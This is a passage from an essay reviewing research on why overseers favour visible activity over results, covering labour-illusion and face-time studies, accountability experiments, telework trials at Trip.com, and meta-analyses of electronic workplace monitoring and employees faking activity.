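A visible search therefore did not excuse a bad result. Participants seem to have reasoned that a service that tries hard and still does badly can't be very good. This limits how far visible effort can mislead an overseer, but only if the overseer notices that the result is bad. An overseer can see at a glance that a photograph is unappealing, but a wrong total for museum tickets looks like a decent result to someone who hasn't checked the prices.

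Running these experiments in a workplace adds a complication, because people, unlike software, can respond to an audience. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found that customers who could see employees at work perceived more effort and valued the service more. But employees who could see their customers felt more appreciated and were more willing to exert effort. So if diners are happier after a restaurant opens up its kitchen, part of the reason may be that the food is better.

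### Being seen at the office

Supervisors often judge the worker as well as the work. In *How passive 'face time' affects perceptions of employees*, Elsbach, Cable and Sherman (2010) studied what supervisors conclude from merely seeing someone at work. Passive face time is being visible at work without interacting with the observer, who need not know what the person is doing or how well. In a qualitative study of professional office workers, they identified two forms. "Expected" face time, during normal hours, led observers to see a person as dependable. "Extracurricular" face time, during evenings, early mornings or weekends, led them to see the person as committed.

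The researchers then tested whether people draw these conclusions without meaning to, using a method described in *Why Showing Your Face at Work Matters* (Elsbach and Cable, 2012). Managers from a dozen industries read short descriptions of employees and later tried to recall which traits the descriptions had listed. A manager might read about someone who worked late at the office and then wrongly recall that the text had called this person "committed". The researchers took such mistakes as a sign that the manager had inferred the trait while reading and then misremembered it as part of the text.

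Managers were 9% more likely to attribute "dependable" and "responsible" in this way to people with expected face time, and 25% more likely to attribute "committed" and "dedicated" to people with extracurricular face time. Both results were statistically significant in each experiment. In *When the punk wishes you a great day, he still appears friendly*, Mangels and Degner (2023) call the broader phenomenon, the spontaneous inference of traits from behaviour, one of the most robust effects in research on how people perceive others.

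The memory test is good evidence that the inference is automatic, but it doesn't show that the inference is wrong. Someone who regularly stays late may well be more committed than average. The managers also had no sales figures or finished projects to compare with their impression, so the experiments can't show how much that impression would influence a real appraisal. Elsbach and Cable think remote workers can miss out on raises and promotions because of it, even when they are equally productive, but testing that would require evidence from actual careers.

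They do have evidence of how remote workers respond. Among those they studied, 83% made regular status reports by phone or email, 35% took care to be especially visible on days in the office, and 20% sent emails or voicemails early or late in the day. One worker left voicemails late in the evening because the boss's system recorded the time of each message and whether it came from home. Status reports may be useful to a manager, but choosing when to send a message so that the boss sees a late timestamp is an attempt to look busy.

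Elsbach and Cable recommend judging people by measured output or expert evaluations of their projects, instead of by traits such as "leadership ability". They also warn against relying on colleagues to correct a manager's impression, because colleagues may unconsciously draw the same conclusions from an empty desk.

### What might produce the effect

Kruger and colleagues suggest that people can't easily judge a poem's quality, so they infer it from whether the poem took 4 hours or 18, because they believe that effort improves poems. If so, the effect should depend on that belief. Cho and Schwarz (2008) tested this in *Of great art and untalented artists*. In one experiment, they reminded some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. In the other, they prompted the same ideas more subtly, by asking participants to judge either the work's quality or the artist's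 talent first. Participants inferred quality from effort only when they had in mind the idea that good art takes effort.

Under some conditions, effort can count against the work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked undergraduates to mark 20 drawings from a test of everyday creativity. Across three experiments, students gave a drawing lower marks when they believed more effort had gone into it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people hold different beliefs about everyday and professional creativity. Perhaps labouring over a simple drawing looks like a lack of ability. Both studies suggest that people interpret effort according to what they think the task requires, which is hard to explain if visible effort always makes work look better.

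In automatic trait inference, by contrast, the observer's impression of the worker influences how they judge the work. For example, an observer who sees someone at a desk at nine in the evening may come to see that person as committed, and later read their work differently as a result. This would explain why managers in interviews seemed unaware of being influenced. A researcher could distinguish it from the belief about effort by asking observers to rate a second piece of work by the same person, without telling them how long it took. Only an impression of the person should carry over to the second piece, because an inference about hours would apply just to the first.

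Buell and Norton favour gratitude as the explanation. In their data, participants who saw the display had a stronger sense that the service had made an effort. That sense was associated with warmer feelings towards the company, which were associated with higher ratings. But participants answered all of these questions after using the service, and some might have reported more effort and gratitude because they already liked it. Gratitude also cannot explain observers' faith in supervision, since nobody had supervised the advertisement for their benefit. Customers may be grateful while observers draw inferences, in which case their similar ratings have different causes.

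Overseers may also favour visible work because it is easy to read about or recall. A tidy account of the work is pleasant to read, and the reader may mistake this for a quality of the result. A worker who is often in view may come to mind quickly when a manager writes appraisals. Psychologists had long reported that people base judgements on how easily examples come to mind, but Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, can fully explain 200 significant findings of this kind. The only registered replication, for which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, was consistent with that argument. This does not refute every claim about ease, but it is a reason to ask for direct evidence that ease affects how people judge visible work.

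Comparing two records of the same finished job, one short and clear and the other long and laborious, with dead ends and corrections, would provide some evidence of whether people respond to effort or to ease. If they respond to effort, they should prefer the result that comes with the laborious record. If they respond to ease, they should prefer the result that comes with the clear one. The existing experiments cannot settle this because their displays of effort were also easy to follow. Buell and Norton's animation, for example, showed hard work in the form of a neat list.

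### When the shortcut is sensible

One reply is that effort usually does go with quality. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out that, other things being equal, paintings worked on for longer and books written and revised over a long time tend to be better. Judging quality by effort will sometimes fail, as when an inspired artist makes something excellent in an afternoon, but ignoring effort altogether might lead to more mistakes.

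The armour experiment fits this reply rather well. Suppose the error in a viewer's estimate of quality has a standard deviation of 2 when the estimate comes from a sharp picture, and 4 when it comes from a blurred picture or from the blacksmith's hours. If the errors are unrelated, an ideal judge would weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which gives the hours a weight of 0.2 alongside the sharp picture and 0.5 alongside the blurred one. The participants also relied more on the hours when the picture was blurred. Kruger and colleagues' result is evidence that people use effort as a shortcut, but it isn't by itself evidence that they use it badly.

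In the experiments with the advertisement, the poem, the paintings, the armour and the flights, the work was the same, so better work cannot explain the higher ratings. This rules out one version of the reply. But the participants didn't know the work was the same. A reader who hears that a poem took 18 hours can't know that the researcher chose the number, and in ordinary life the number might be informative. To show that such a reader overreacts, a researcher would need to know how much better poems usually are when they take 18 hours, and how much of that improvement the reader can already see on the page.

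The travel experiments come closer to showing a real error. In the second one, participants could see that both sites had found the same flights at the same prices, so they could learn little more about quality from the display. Most of them still chose to wait if they could watch the search. They might have hoped that the site that showed its search would do better next time, though it had just done no better. The participants' judgement in the fourth experiment is harder to justify. All of them could find out how many sites the service had searched, so the animation added almost nothing to what they knew about the work. It still raised their ratings, while searching 36 sites rather than 3, a real sign of thoroughness, had no significant effect.

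The defence of the shortcut also assumes that effort is hard to fake. A blacksmith is unlikely to spend 110 hours on a helmet that doesn't need them. A website can easily run an animation whether or not it is searching, and Buell and Norton's website showed the same number of fares however long the wait. People may not adjust for how much easier this kind of effort is to fake. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 70 university students in which signs of effort improved opinions of AI-generated work too, although a survey this small is weak evidence.

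## The view that visible activity meets the overseer's own needs

The previous two views assume that overseers look at work to judge it. A third view is that overseers want to see activity for their own benefit. Watching may give them a sense of control, reassure them, or provide a defence if the work goes wrong, however little the activity reveals about quality. If this view is right, better measures of results will not end the demand for visible activity.

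### Control for its own sake

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to measure how much people value control itself. One participant, the principal, had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more and made success more likely. The principal could keep this right or hand it to an agent, and stated the lowest effort from the agent at which they would hand it over. At that level of effort, the principal should find the two options equally good. Each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and prizes, so the experimenters also offered the principal the same two gambles with no decision attached, and measured how much each was worth to them.

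Most people valued the gamble that came from handing over the decision more than the one that came from keeping it, by about 17% on average, so they had been demanding extra money to give up control. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, João Ferreira and colleagues ran experiments in France and Japan to test whether people want control for the sake of independence from others, power, or self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for itself, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. Someone who wants to rely on themselves would presumably rather do a job than read a log of it, so these experiments explain a reluctance to delegate better than they explain a preference for evidence of activity.

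Overseers who have delegated a job may still find it hard to leave the agent alone. In *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, Dickinson and Villeval (2004) had 182 students in Lyon play principals and agents over 20 rounds. In each round, the agent had a minute to climb a hidden curve on a screen by clicking a button, and could pay for faster steps. The agent earned 100 points for reaching a height of 75. An agent who stopped short also earned 100 unless audited, in which case the pay fell to 60 for a height between 40 and 75, and to 20 for anything lower. The principal chose only the probability of an audit, which the agent learned before starting. A probability of up to 20% was free, 50% cost the principal 15 points, and 100% cost 84.

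Principals ruled out an audit in only 53 of 1,820 cases. On average, they chose a 36% chance of an audit for agents they had met and talked to, and 37% for strangers. Dickinson and Villeval conclude that principals did not trust agents enough to leave them unmonitored, although about a quarter of agents reached the target even when they knew there would be no audit.

The rules of the game suggest a simpler explanation for this than a taste for control. A 20% chance of an audit cost nothing and might save on wages, so a principal who cared only about money had little reason to choose zero. Principals also did not audit far too often. When their income rose with the agent's output, they chose an average probability of 39%, below the 50% that would have been most profitable with purely selfish agents. When they received a fixed fee, they chose 34%, slightly above the predicted 30%. The audits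 checked output, not activity, and because principals learned the output at the end of each round with or without an audit, an audit gave them only the power to pay less.

Using this power could be self-defeating. When the principal's income depended on output, strangers produced about one more unit for each extra ten percentage points of audit probability, but agents the principal had met produced no more. In the pairs who had met, principals earned an average of 93 points a round when they ruled out an audit and 68 when they set the probability above 50%. But principals also audited more after a poor round, so part of this gap may be due to differences between the agents.

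Agents may reduce their effort when controlled because they take control as a sign of distrust. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave each agent 120 points, and each point the agent gave up was worth two to the principal. Before the agent chose how much to give, the principal could require a minimum of 10 points or leave the choice open. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum, although a selfish agent would have given nothing without it. The average was about 17.5 points with the requirement and 23 without it. When the minimum was 20, agents gave an average of about 25.4 points with the requirement and 26.7 without it, so control still brought principals no gain.

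About seven in ten principals chose not to impose a minimum of 10 on the agent, which counts against a general craving for control. The hidden costs of control may also be smaller than they first appeared. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published four repetitions of the experiment with 476 participants. They again found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control.

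None of these experiments let overseers choose between seeing the work and seeing the result, so they are only indirect evidence about a preference for visible activity. But only seeing the work lets an overseer step in in time to stop or redirect an agent, so an overseer who wants control could ask to see it even when results are a better guide to quality.

### A defence if things go wrong

Most overseers also have to answer to someone. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, and under what rules. People answer for how they reached a decision under process accountability, and for how it turned out under outcome accountability. A doctor, for example, might have to show either that a treatment followed good practice or that the patients recovered.

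Process accountability offers some protection against bad luck, because a person who followed the approved method can claim to have done everything possible. This could lead an overseer to prefer evidence of activity, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 in every 100 pieces of work contain a serious error. Reading the record of the work catches six of these errors, and testing the result catches nine. Superiors blame the overseer for 20% of missed errors if there is a signed review of the record, and for 90% if there is not. On average, they will blame an overseer who reads the record for 0.8 errors per 100 pieces of work (4 × 0.2), and one who tests the result for 0.9 (1 × 0.9). An overseer who cares only about avoiding blame will therefore read the record, even though this misses four errors instead of one.

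Early experiments suggested that process accountability generally improves decisions. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who had to answer for their process searched for information more thoroughly and gave better-calibrated probabilities. They were also less likely to keep putting money into a failing project because of what they had already spent. One explanation is that people think more flexibly when they know a defensible method will protect them, whereas a demand for results adds stress but no guidance on how to get them.

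Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants under process accountability did not know what their judges considered a good method, so they had to think of one that almost anyone would accept. Organisations usually tell their staff the approved method, and staff can then follow it even when it is bad. Participants under process accountability also typically expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected. Many of those under outcome accountability never met an interviewer and only had the chance to earn a bonus. The comparison may have measured the effect of respect as well as that of the rules.

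De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the benefit of process accountability also depended on the task. It improved judgement when each clue contributed separately to the answer, but not when one clue changed the meaning of another.

Most of these experiments took a single session, which gave people little chance to learn what worked. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. Participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and could revise their forecasts until the outcome was known. Some were accountable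 for how well they applied a set of guidelines, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Others received the same training but were accountable only for their accuracy, and a hybrid group was accountable for both.

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy beat those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But process accountability led people to share their knowledge in a form others could use, which made the others more accurate. The hybrid group forecast better than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group. As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, a critic can always object that particular guidelines were too vague or wrong for the task. The tournament also suited outcome accountability because its questions had clear answers within months. An overseer whose results take years to appear cannot hold people accountable this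 way.

People who have to justify themselves may also choose evidence to suit their audience. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead managers to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. This supports the idea that overseers protect themselves, but it does not show that they do so by favouring visible activity, since their audience may prefer figures.

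Managers also differ in the kind of accountability they want to impose on others. Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013), in *Accountability and Ideology*, found that conservative managers preferred outcome accountability and liberal managers preferred process accountability when the researchers did not specify a policy area. The split was wider for public schools and reversed for affirmative action. Patil and colleagues connect such disagreements to trust. Partisans tend to want outcome accountability, with no excuses, for people they distrust, and process accountability for people they trust. This fits poorly with the idea that anxious overseers want to watch, because the partisans responded to distrust by asking for results.

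### Audits as rituals

Sociologists have made a similar argument about whole institutions. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, described how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could rarely judge teaching or medical care directly, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling its own quality, and the organisation produced the documents they required. Power called these checks "rituals of verification". They reassure ministers and the public that someone is in control, even if teaching and care are no better. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

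Power's argument fits an early version of Ouchi's scheme. In 1977 Ouchi predicted that organisations would fall back on ritual when they could neither measure the output nor specify the right behaviour, but two years later he replaced ritual with clan control (Liu, Yetton and Sauer, 2010, *Organizational control and project performance*). Universities and hospitals come close to meeting the conditions for ritual in much of their work. But Power's argument is mainly an interpretation of how institutions changed, and he gives no estimate of how often an audit improves the work it covers. Ritual may also be less inevitable than Ouchi's scheme implies. Liu and colleagues cite research on drug development, which is highly uncertain work, where controlling outputs was associated with more innovation.

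The political scientist James C. Scott traced the demand for readable records to the needs of the state. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he used "legibility" for how governments simplify land and people so that officials can count and manage them from a distance. His meaning is broader than how easily an outsider can follow a piece of work. One of his main examples is German forestry from the late eighteenth century. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, so that officials could estimate timber and revenue from tables. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did much worse, partly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the tables left out.

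Scott's officials counted timber, which is a result. They needed a record they could read from an office, and this led them to use a narrow measure of output rather than watch the foresters more closely. The demand for legibility can therefore lead overseers to prefer either evidence of activity or evidence of results.

### Evidence that managers can show to others

*Organizational Control* (Ouchi and Maguire, 1975), a study of employees at five levels of hierarchy, provides a test of the self-protection argument. If self-protection leads overseers to prefer activity, managers who need to justify themselves should rely more on watching employees work. Ouchi and Maguire instead found that managers used output measures when they needed legitimate evidence of performance. Managers supervised behaviour when they understood how the work produced the result and could therefore give useful instructions.

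The finding about behaviour supports the view that overseers watch when watching is informative. The two kinds of control were also independent, so managers who supervised closely did not necessarily measure results less. This undermines the common picture of a manager who looks at activity instead of results.

Managers may turn to output measures because they cannot easily pass on what they have seen. A shop manager who has watched an assistant deal patiently with difficult customers can act on that knowledge, but head office has only the manager's word for it. A sales figure means the same to both. Similarly, in the invented example of the 100 pieces of work, suppose superiors accept a test result as readily as a signed review. Testing then leads to blame 0.2 times per 100 pieces instead of 0.9, so an overseer who wants only to avoid blame will test.

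Overseers who want to protect themselves will therefore favour whatever evidence their own judges will accept. A sales director may want figures, while a court or regulator may first ask whether the overseer followed the required procedure. Laws on logging and overseeing AI systems encourage courts and regulators to ask this. What counts as a defence can also change. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that politicians blame intelligence agencies both for false alarms and for missed threats, even when nobody could have predicted the event. They say this rewards "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". They propose measuring forecast accuracy in a way that rival political camps can trust, which would give the agencies a defence based on results.

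Ouchi and Maguire's study is limited as evidence about motives because it shows only which conditions went with each kind of control. Managers may have used output measures for reasons the study did not capture. Task characteristics and the other individual-level variables explained only about a quarter of the variation in control. Ouchi and Maguire also treated behaviour control as personal surveillance, which leaves an overseer little to show a superior afterwards. Software logs now let an overseer produce a record of activity as easily as a sales figure.

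Researchers could test the self-protection claim more directly by giving all overseers the same activity log and the same reliable test of the result. They could tell some overseers that a superior will ask how they checked the work, and others that the superior will look only at the errors they missed. If overseers use the log to protect themselves, those expecting questions about their method should spend more time on it, even though the test is the better guide to the result.

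## What telework and monitoring studies show about managers

Telework, or working away from the office, lets researchers test the three explanations in real workplaces. Managers can't see staff who work from home at their desks, but the company still records the calls they answer, the code they write or the sales they make. Researchers can compare what managers fear or believe about absent staff with what those staff produce.

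If managers watch staff because watching is informative, being unable to see them should do little harm in jobs with good measures of results, and more in jobs without them. If visible effort distorts managers' judgement, people who work from home should get lower ratings and fewer promotions than equally productive colleagues in the office, while people who merely look busy should do well. If watching meets managers' own needs, they should resist telework and pay for monitoring even where neither affects results.

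A manager who opposes telework may want control or may honestly expect output to fall, so the predictions of the two explanations overlap. It helps to know first whether output does fall.

### A call centre sends its staff home

The Chinese travel company Ctrip (later Trip.com) ran what Bloom, Liang and colleagues believe was the first randomised experiment on working from home (*Does Working from Home Work?*, 2014). Senior managers hoped to save on office rent in Shanghai and keep staff longer, but they worried that call-centre employees, most of them young, would slack off without a supervisor nearby.

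Of 996 employees in two departments, 503 were interested in working from home, and 249 of these met the conditions, which included having a private room to work in. Among the 249, those with even-numbered birthdays worked from home four days a week for nine months, and the rest stayed in the office. Both groups used the same equipment, took calls from the same central server and worked under the same pay scheme.

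The home workers' performance rose by 13% relative to the office group's. Most of the gain came from working more minutes in each shift, because they took shorter breaks and fewer sick days. They also handled slightly more calls per minute, which they attributed to the quiet. Quality did not fall, as measured by the share of calls that led to an order and by an outside team's scores for a random 1% of calls. Over the nine months, 17% of the home workers quit, compared with 35% of the office group. The weaker half of the staff improved about as much as the stronger half, although managers had expected the weaker half to do far worse at home.

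Supervisors in the experiment could no longer see the workers, but they still had evidence of activity. Team leaders could produce a daily report on each person from the company's database, so they could easily spot someone who wasn't taking calls. The experiment suggests that having a supervisor in the room adds little when records are this good, as the informativeness principle would predict.

The experiment also shows how accurate results can mislead. Business slowed during those nine months, partly because the Shanghai Expo had ended, and the home workers' output fell below its earlier level. Only the comparison with the office group showed that working from home had helped. Ctrip had first considered a pilot without random assignment, and its managers said that in such a pilot they could have taken the fall as proof that home working failed.

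### Promotion at equal performance

Between December 2010 and September 2012, 17 people from the home group and 23 from the slightly smaller office group were promoted or moved to a more advanced role. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the home workers had performed better, and better performers were more likely to advance. When Bloom and colleagues compared people with equal performance, home workers had a promotion rate about 50% lower, although this result was only weakly significant.

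The promotion penalty for working from home looks like visibility bias, and some employees and managers described it that way in interviews. Some home workers went back to the office to avoid the penalty. Bloom and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People at home may have had less chance to develop the personal skills that a team leader needs, in which case the supervisors were right to pass them over. Or they may not have applied, because promotion meant returning to the office.

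The comparison is also flawed because working from home itself raised people's output. A home worker who only matched an office worker's total may have been slightly less capable but helped by a quiet room. In that case, a supervisor who judged both of them perfectly would promote the office worker more often. The promotion figures also extend a year past the end of the experiment, by which time about half of the home group had chosen to return to the office. The penalty suggests, but doesn't establish, that supervisors gave presence too much weight.

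### Two days a week at home

Call-centre work is unusually easy to measure. Ten years later the same company tried telework with 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance, whose work depends much more on teams. *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2022) reports that the key obstacle before the trial was managers' concern that people would underperform on their days at home.

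*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports on a trial that ran from August 2021 to January 2022. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in all week. The researchers found that the option cut resignations by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%. They found no sign of harm to performance reviews over the next two years, to promotions, or to the amount of code that 653 engineers wrote.

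A study can find no significant difference because it was too small to detect one, so Bloom and colleagues also tested how large a difference they could rule out. Their figures rule out a gap in reviews of more than about 0.15 of a grade on a five-grade scale. For code, they could rule out a 10% change. The evidence on promotions is weaker, because in at least two of the four half-years they could not rule out a gap of two percentage points.

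These reviews draw on the opinions of managers and colleagues, so they don't purely measure results, but they can help show whether managers penalized people for working from home. If managers had done so, home workers should have received lower ratings, unless they also did better work and the two effects cancelled out. The count of code, which doesn't depend on anyone's impression, makes that cancellation less likely, though lines of code are a crude measure of an engineer's work.

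The test was mild, however. Volunteers worked from home on about 55% of the days they were allowed to, and everyone else on about 40%, so a typical employee was out of sight for roughly one day a week. A manager who sees someone on the other four days has little reason to doubt that they work.

The employees were more worried about being absent. Only 518 volunteered at first, and the company suspected that the others feared looking unambitious. It then enrolled the remaining 1,094, and those who got the option used it fairly often. Volunteers and non-volunteers had the same average score in earlier reviews, so a manager at Trip.com who took volunteering as a sign of a weak employee would have been wrong. That inference might have been right at one large American company, where Natalia Emanuel and Emma Harrington found that the people who chose remote work were less productive to begin with.

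The experiment included 395 managers, of whom only 314 answered the survey before it began and 324 the one afterwards. On average, they first expected working from home to lower productivity by 2.6%, and later estimated that it raised productivity by 1.0%. The survey asked about "your productivity", so the managers were describing their own work, and the change is not clear evidence that they gave up a prejudice about their staff working from home. Opinions also improved by similar amounts among people who could work from home and people who could not. Seeing colleagues work from home may have been enough to change people's minds, or opinion may have shifted for some other reason during those six months.

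The company's next decision is better evidence of how its leaders weighed results. The executive committee looked at the data and voted to extend the policy to everyone immediately, reasoning that each resignation cost about $20,000. Any need these executives had to see people at their desks was weaker than their interest in the savings. James Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company and chaired it during both experiments. His co-authors had no financial ties to the company, and it did not screen the findings.

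### What distance takes away

The trial left out interns and staff on probation because the company thought they needed to learn on site. These are the people distance is most likely to harm. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Emanuel, Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company with two buildings a few blocks apart. Before the pandemic, engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received about a fifth more online feedback on their code than engineers on divided teams. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed. But sitting together also reduced how much code engineers wrote, especially senior engineers, who were spending time helping others.

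A manager who counted only finished code would therefore conclude that distance helps. This is another case of the multitask problem, because the measure leaves out training. An office requirement may help protect training.

Working entirely from home also looks riskier than a hybrid week. Bloom and colleagues (2022) describe a study that found large falls in productivity among graduates at an Asian technology company after everyone moved home at the start of the pandemic. They consider the study hard to interpret because the move was sudden and there was no comparison group. But American patent examiners, who work mostly alone, became 4.4% more productive when they could work from anywhere.

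Interviews help explain what managers miss when their staff work remotely. Rebecca Downes, Noelle Donnelly and Urs Daellenbach interviewed experienced managers of remote staff for *Personal connection is the real key to managing remote workers well*, written for the Wellington School of Business and Government. The managers said much of the work was too unpredictable for targets, and teamwork made it hard to tell who had contributed what. So they spent time in conversation, including calls just to keep in touch. The researchers had expected them to set clear targets and then leave people alone.

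These managers missed seeing their staff because they wanted to spot signs of trouble. A sigh or a change of mood in the office can reveal a problem early enough for a manager to help, whereas a missed deadline reveals it only after the damage is done. This is a sensible use of activity evidence, and counting keystrokes would not replace it. However, the researchers relied on managers' accounts of their own methods, and people may prefer to describe themselves as caring rather than watchful. The interviews also don't show that staff managed this way do better work.

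### Consultants who seemed to work eighty hours

In highly paid office work, employers can base rewards partly on hours and availability. Erin Reid's *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (2015) studied a consulting firm that expected its staff to put clients before everything else. Reid drew on 115 interviews, along with performance evaluations and data on who left.

Some consultants worked the 80-hour weeks that the firm admired. Others worked 50 or 60 hours without telling anyone, for instance by choosing local clients so that they travelled less. Reid calls this "passing". According to Boston University's *How Some Men in Business “Pass” as Ideal Workers*, those who passed received the same glowing reviews and promotions as colleagues who worked the full hours. A third group openly asked for lighter schedules and got them, but received weaker reviews and missed out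 on promotions and large bonuses. The ABA Journal's *Can workers get glowing reviews by 'passing' as workaholics?* reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women passed, which is about 20 of the 64 men and two of the 18 women interviewed.

One senior manager arranged his work so he could ski five days a week when he had the chance. Clients liked him and he did his job well, but Reid thinks the firm would have fired him if he had made the arrangement official.

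The firm treated consultants who hid their shorter hours better than those who admitted them, which suggests that it rewarded the appearance of effort. The comparison is imperfect, because those who openly asked for shorter hours often moved to part-time schedules and travelled less, so they may have delivered less. The high marks given to those who hid their hours are weaker evidence, because a firm that judged only results would have given them the same marks if their work was as good as anyone's. Reid had no separate measure of the quality of anyone's advice, so the study does not prove that firms reward the appearance of effort, although people often cite it as proof.

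The firm's own reviews are more direct evidence of bias. Reid found that they repeatedly stressed commitment and availability. One consultant said that during a period of nightly meetings from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m., a colleague due in by 8 a.m. arrived half an hour late and got a poor evaluation. Availability may be part of what such a firm sells, but it is hard to see how that half-hour hurt a client.

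### What monitoring does to the work

When managers could no longer see their employees work, many companies turned to software. *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, reports that in the spring of 2020 managers began using constant check-ins, webcams that stayed on and programs that tracked keystrokes. If watching the work is often the better choice, this kind of electronic monitoring should usually improve performance.

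On average, electronic monitoring doesn't seem to go with better performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined the results of 70 samples in a meta-analysis. They had predicted that monitored employees would perform better.

| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
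|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.10 means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. Counterproductive behaviour includes wasting time online and breaking the employer's rules. Monitoring may provoke it, but companies with badly behaved staff may also monitor more, and most of these studies can't separate the two explanations.

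An average of zero can also result from gains in some workplaces and losses in others. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so it should lie between −0.11 and 0.09 in about two-thirds of settings. In real workplaces, monitoring had a correlation of 0.04 with performance, which is compatible with no effect, and 0.16 with stress. In laboratories, where a task might last five minutes, it had no measurable effect on stress. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and the field studies come mostly from call centres, so they are weaker evidence about the software that tracks office workers today.

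Some research is more favourable to monitoring. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time and found that those under more monitoring performed better, whether the purpose was to develop staff or to prevent misconduct. But the survey did not randomly assign monitoring, so the result might reflect well-run companies both monitoring more and getting better work. The purpose may still matter. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found no improvement in performance when monitoring had no explicit purpose, and better attitudes among workers when it was more open and less invasive.

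In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) tested the effect of giving workers a reason for a surveillance decision. They sorted 434 remote workers on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, into high and low performers. They then randomly varied whether each worker had to keep using a surveillance tool and whether the manager connected this decision to the worker's past performance.

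*Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, by Christine Clark, reports that surveillance had no significant effect on average, but leaving it unexplained did. Low performers who had to keep the monitoring tool without being given a reason produced about 17% less than those who could switch it off. Among high performers, those who could switch it off, also without being given a reason, produced 17% less than those who stayed under surveillance. They did not see escaping surveillance as a reward and said they would rather have had more money.

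So the same tool helped or hurt depending on what workers could infer from the manager's decision. This fits the hidden costs of control that Falk and Kosfeld found, except that here dropping a control could also backfire. It also fits the interviews with managers of remote staff, since both suggest that conversation does something that a tracking program can't. The gains in *Money or Monitoring*, which followed in-person visits, suggest the same.

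### Faking it

Monitoring can also make the evidence it collects less reliable. If a program counts mouse movement as work, people have a reason to move the mouse even when they aren't working. Sum, Shi and Fox (2024), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, studied Reddit posts and interviewed workers in a range of jobs, and found that some used technical tricks to resist surveillance. The simplest is a "mouse jiggler", a cheap device or program that moves the pointer so that a computer never appears idle.

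In June 2024, Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo had fired more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment division. The bank's filings with an industry regulator gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity" that created an impression of active work. The filings did not specify whether these employees were working from home. They also do not show how often such faking goes undetected, and interviews with people who resist surveillance cannot show how common it is among everyone else.

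Even fairly rare faking should still concern an overseer. One worker may use a mouse jiggler during a long client call to protect themselves from a bad measure, while another uses one to take the afternoon off, and the activity record looks the same in both cases. Overseers should give the record less weight as faking becomes more common.

Measuring results doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, as Wells Fargo's earlier scandal over sales goals showed. But faking a result often takes more effort and, unlike faking mouse movement, leaves a victim who may complain.

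### Ordering people back

According to Clark, Elizabeth Lyons suspects that disappointment with digital tools is one reason companies such as Amazon and JPMorgan ordered office staff back five days a week. Her experiment did not test this, and companies give other reasons, including training and culture.

In *Return-to-Office Mandates* (2024), Yuye Ding and Mark Ma tested several explanations for why S&P 500 companies ordered employees back to the office. Companies were more likely to issue a mandate after their shares had done badly. After the mandates, employees' satisfaction fell, but the companies' financial performance and market value did not change significantly. Ding and Ma conclude that managers were using mandates to reassert control and to blame staff for poor results.

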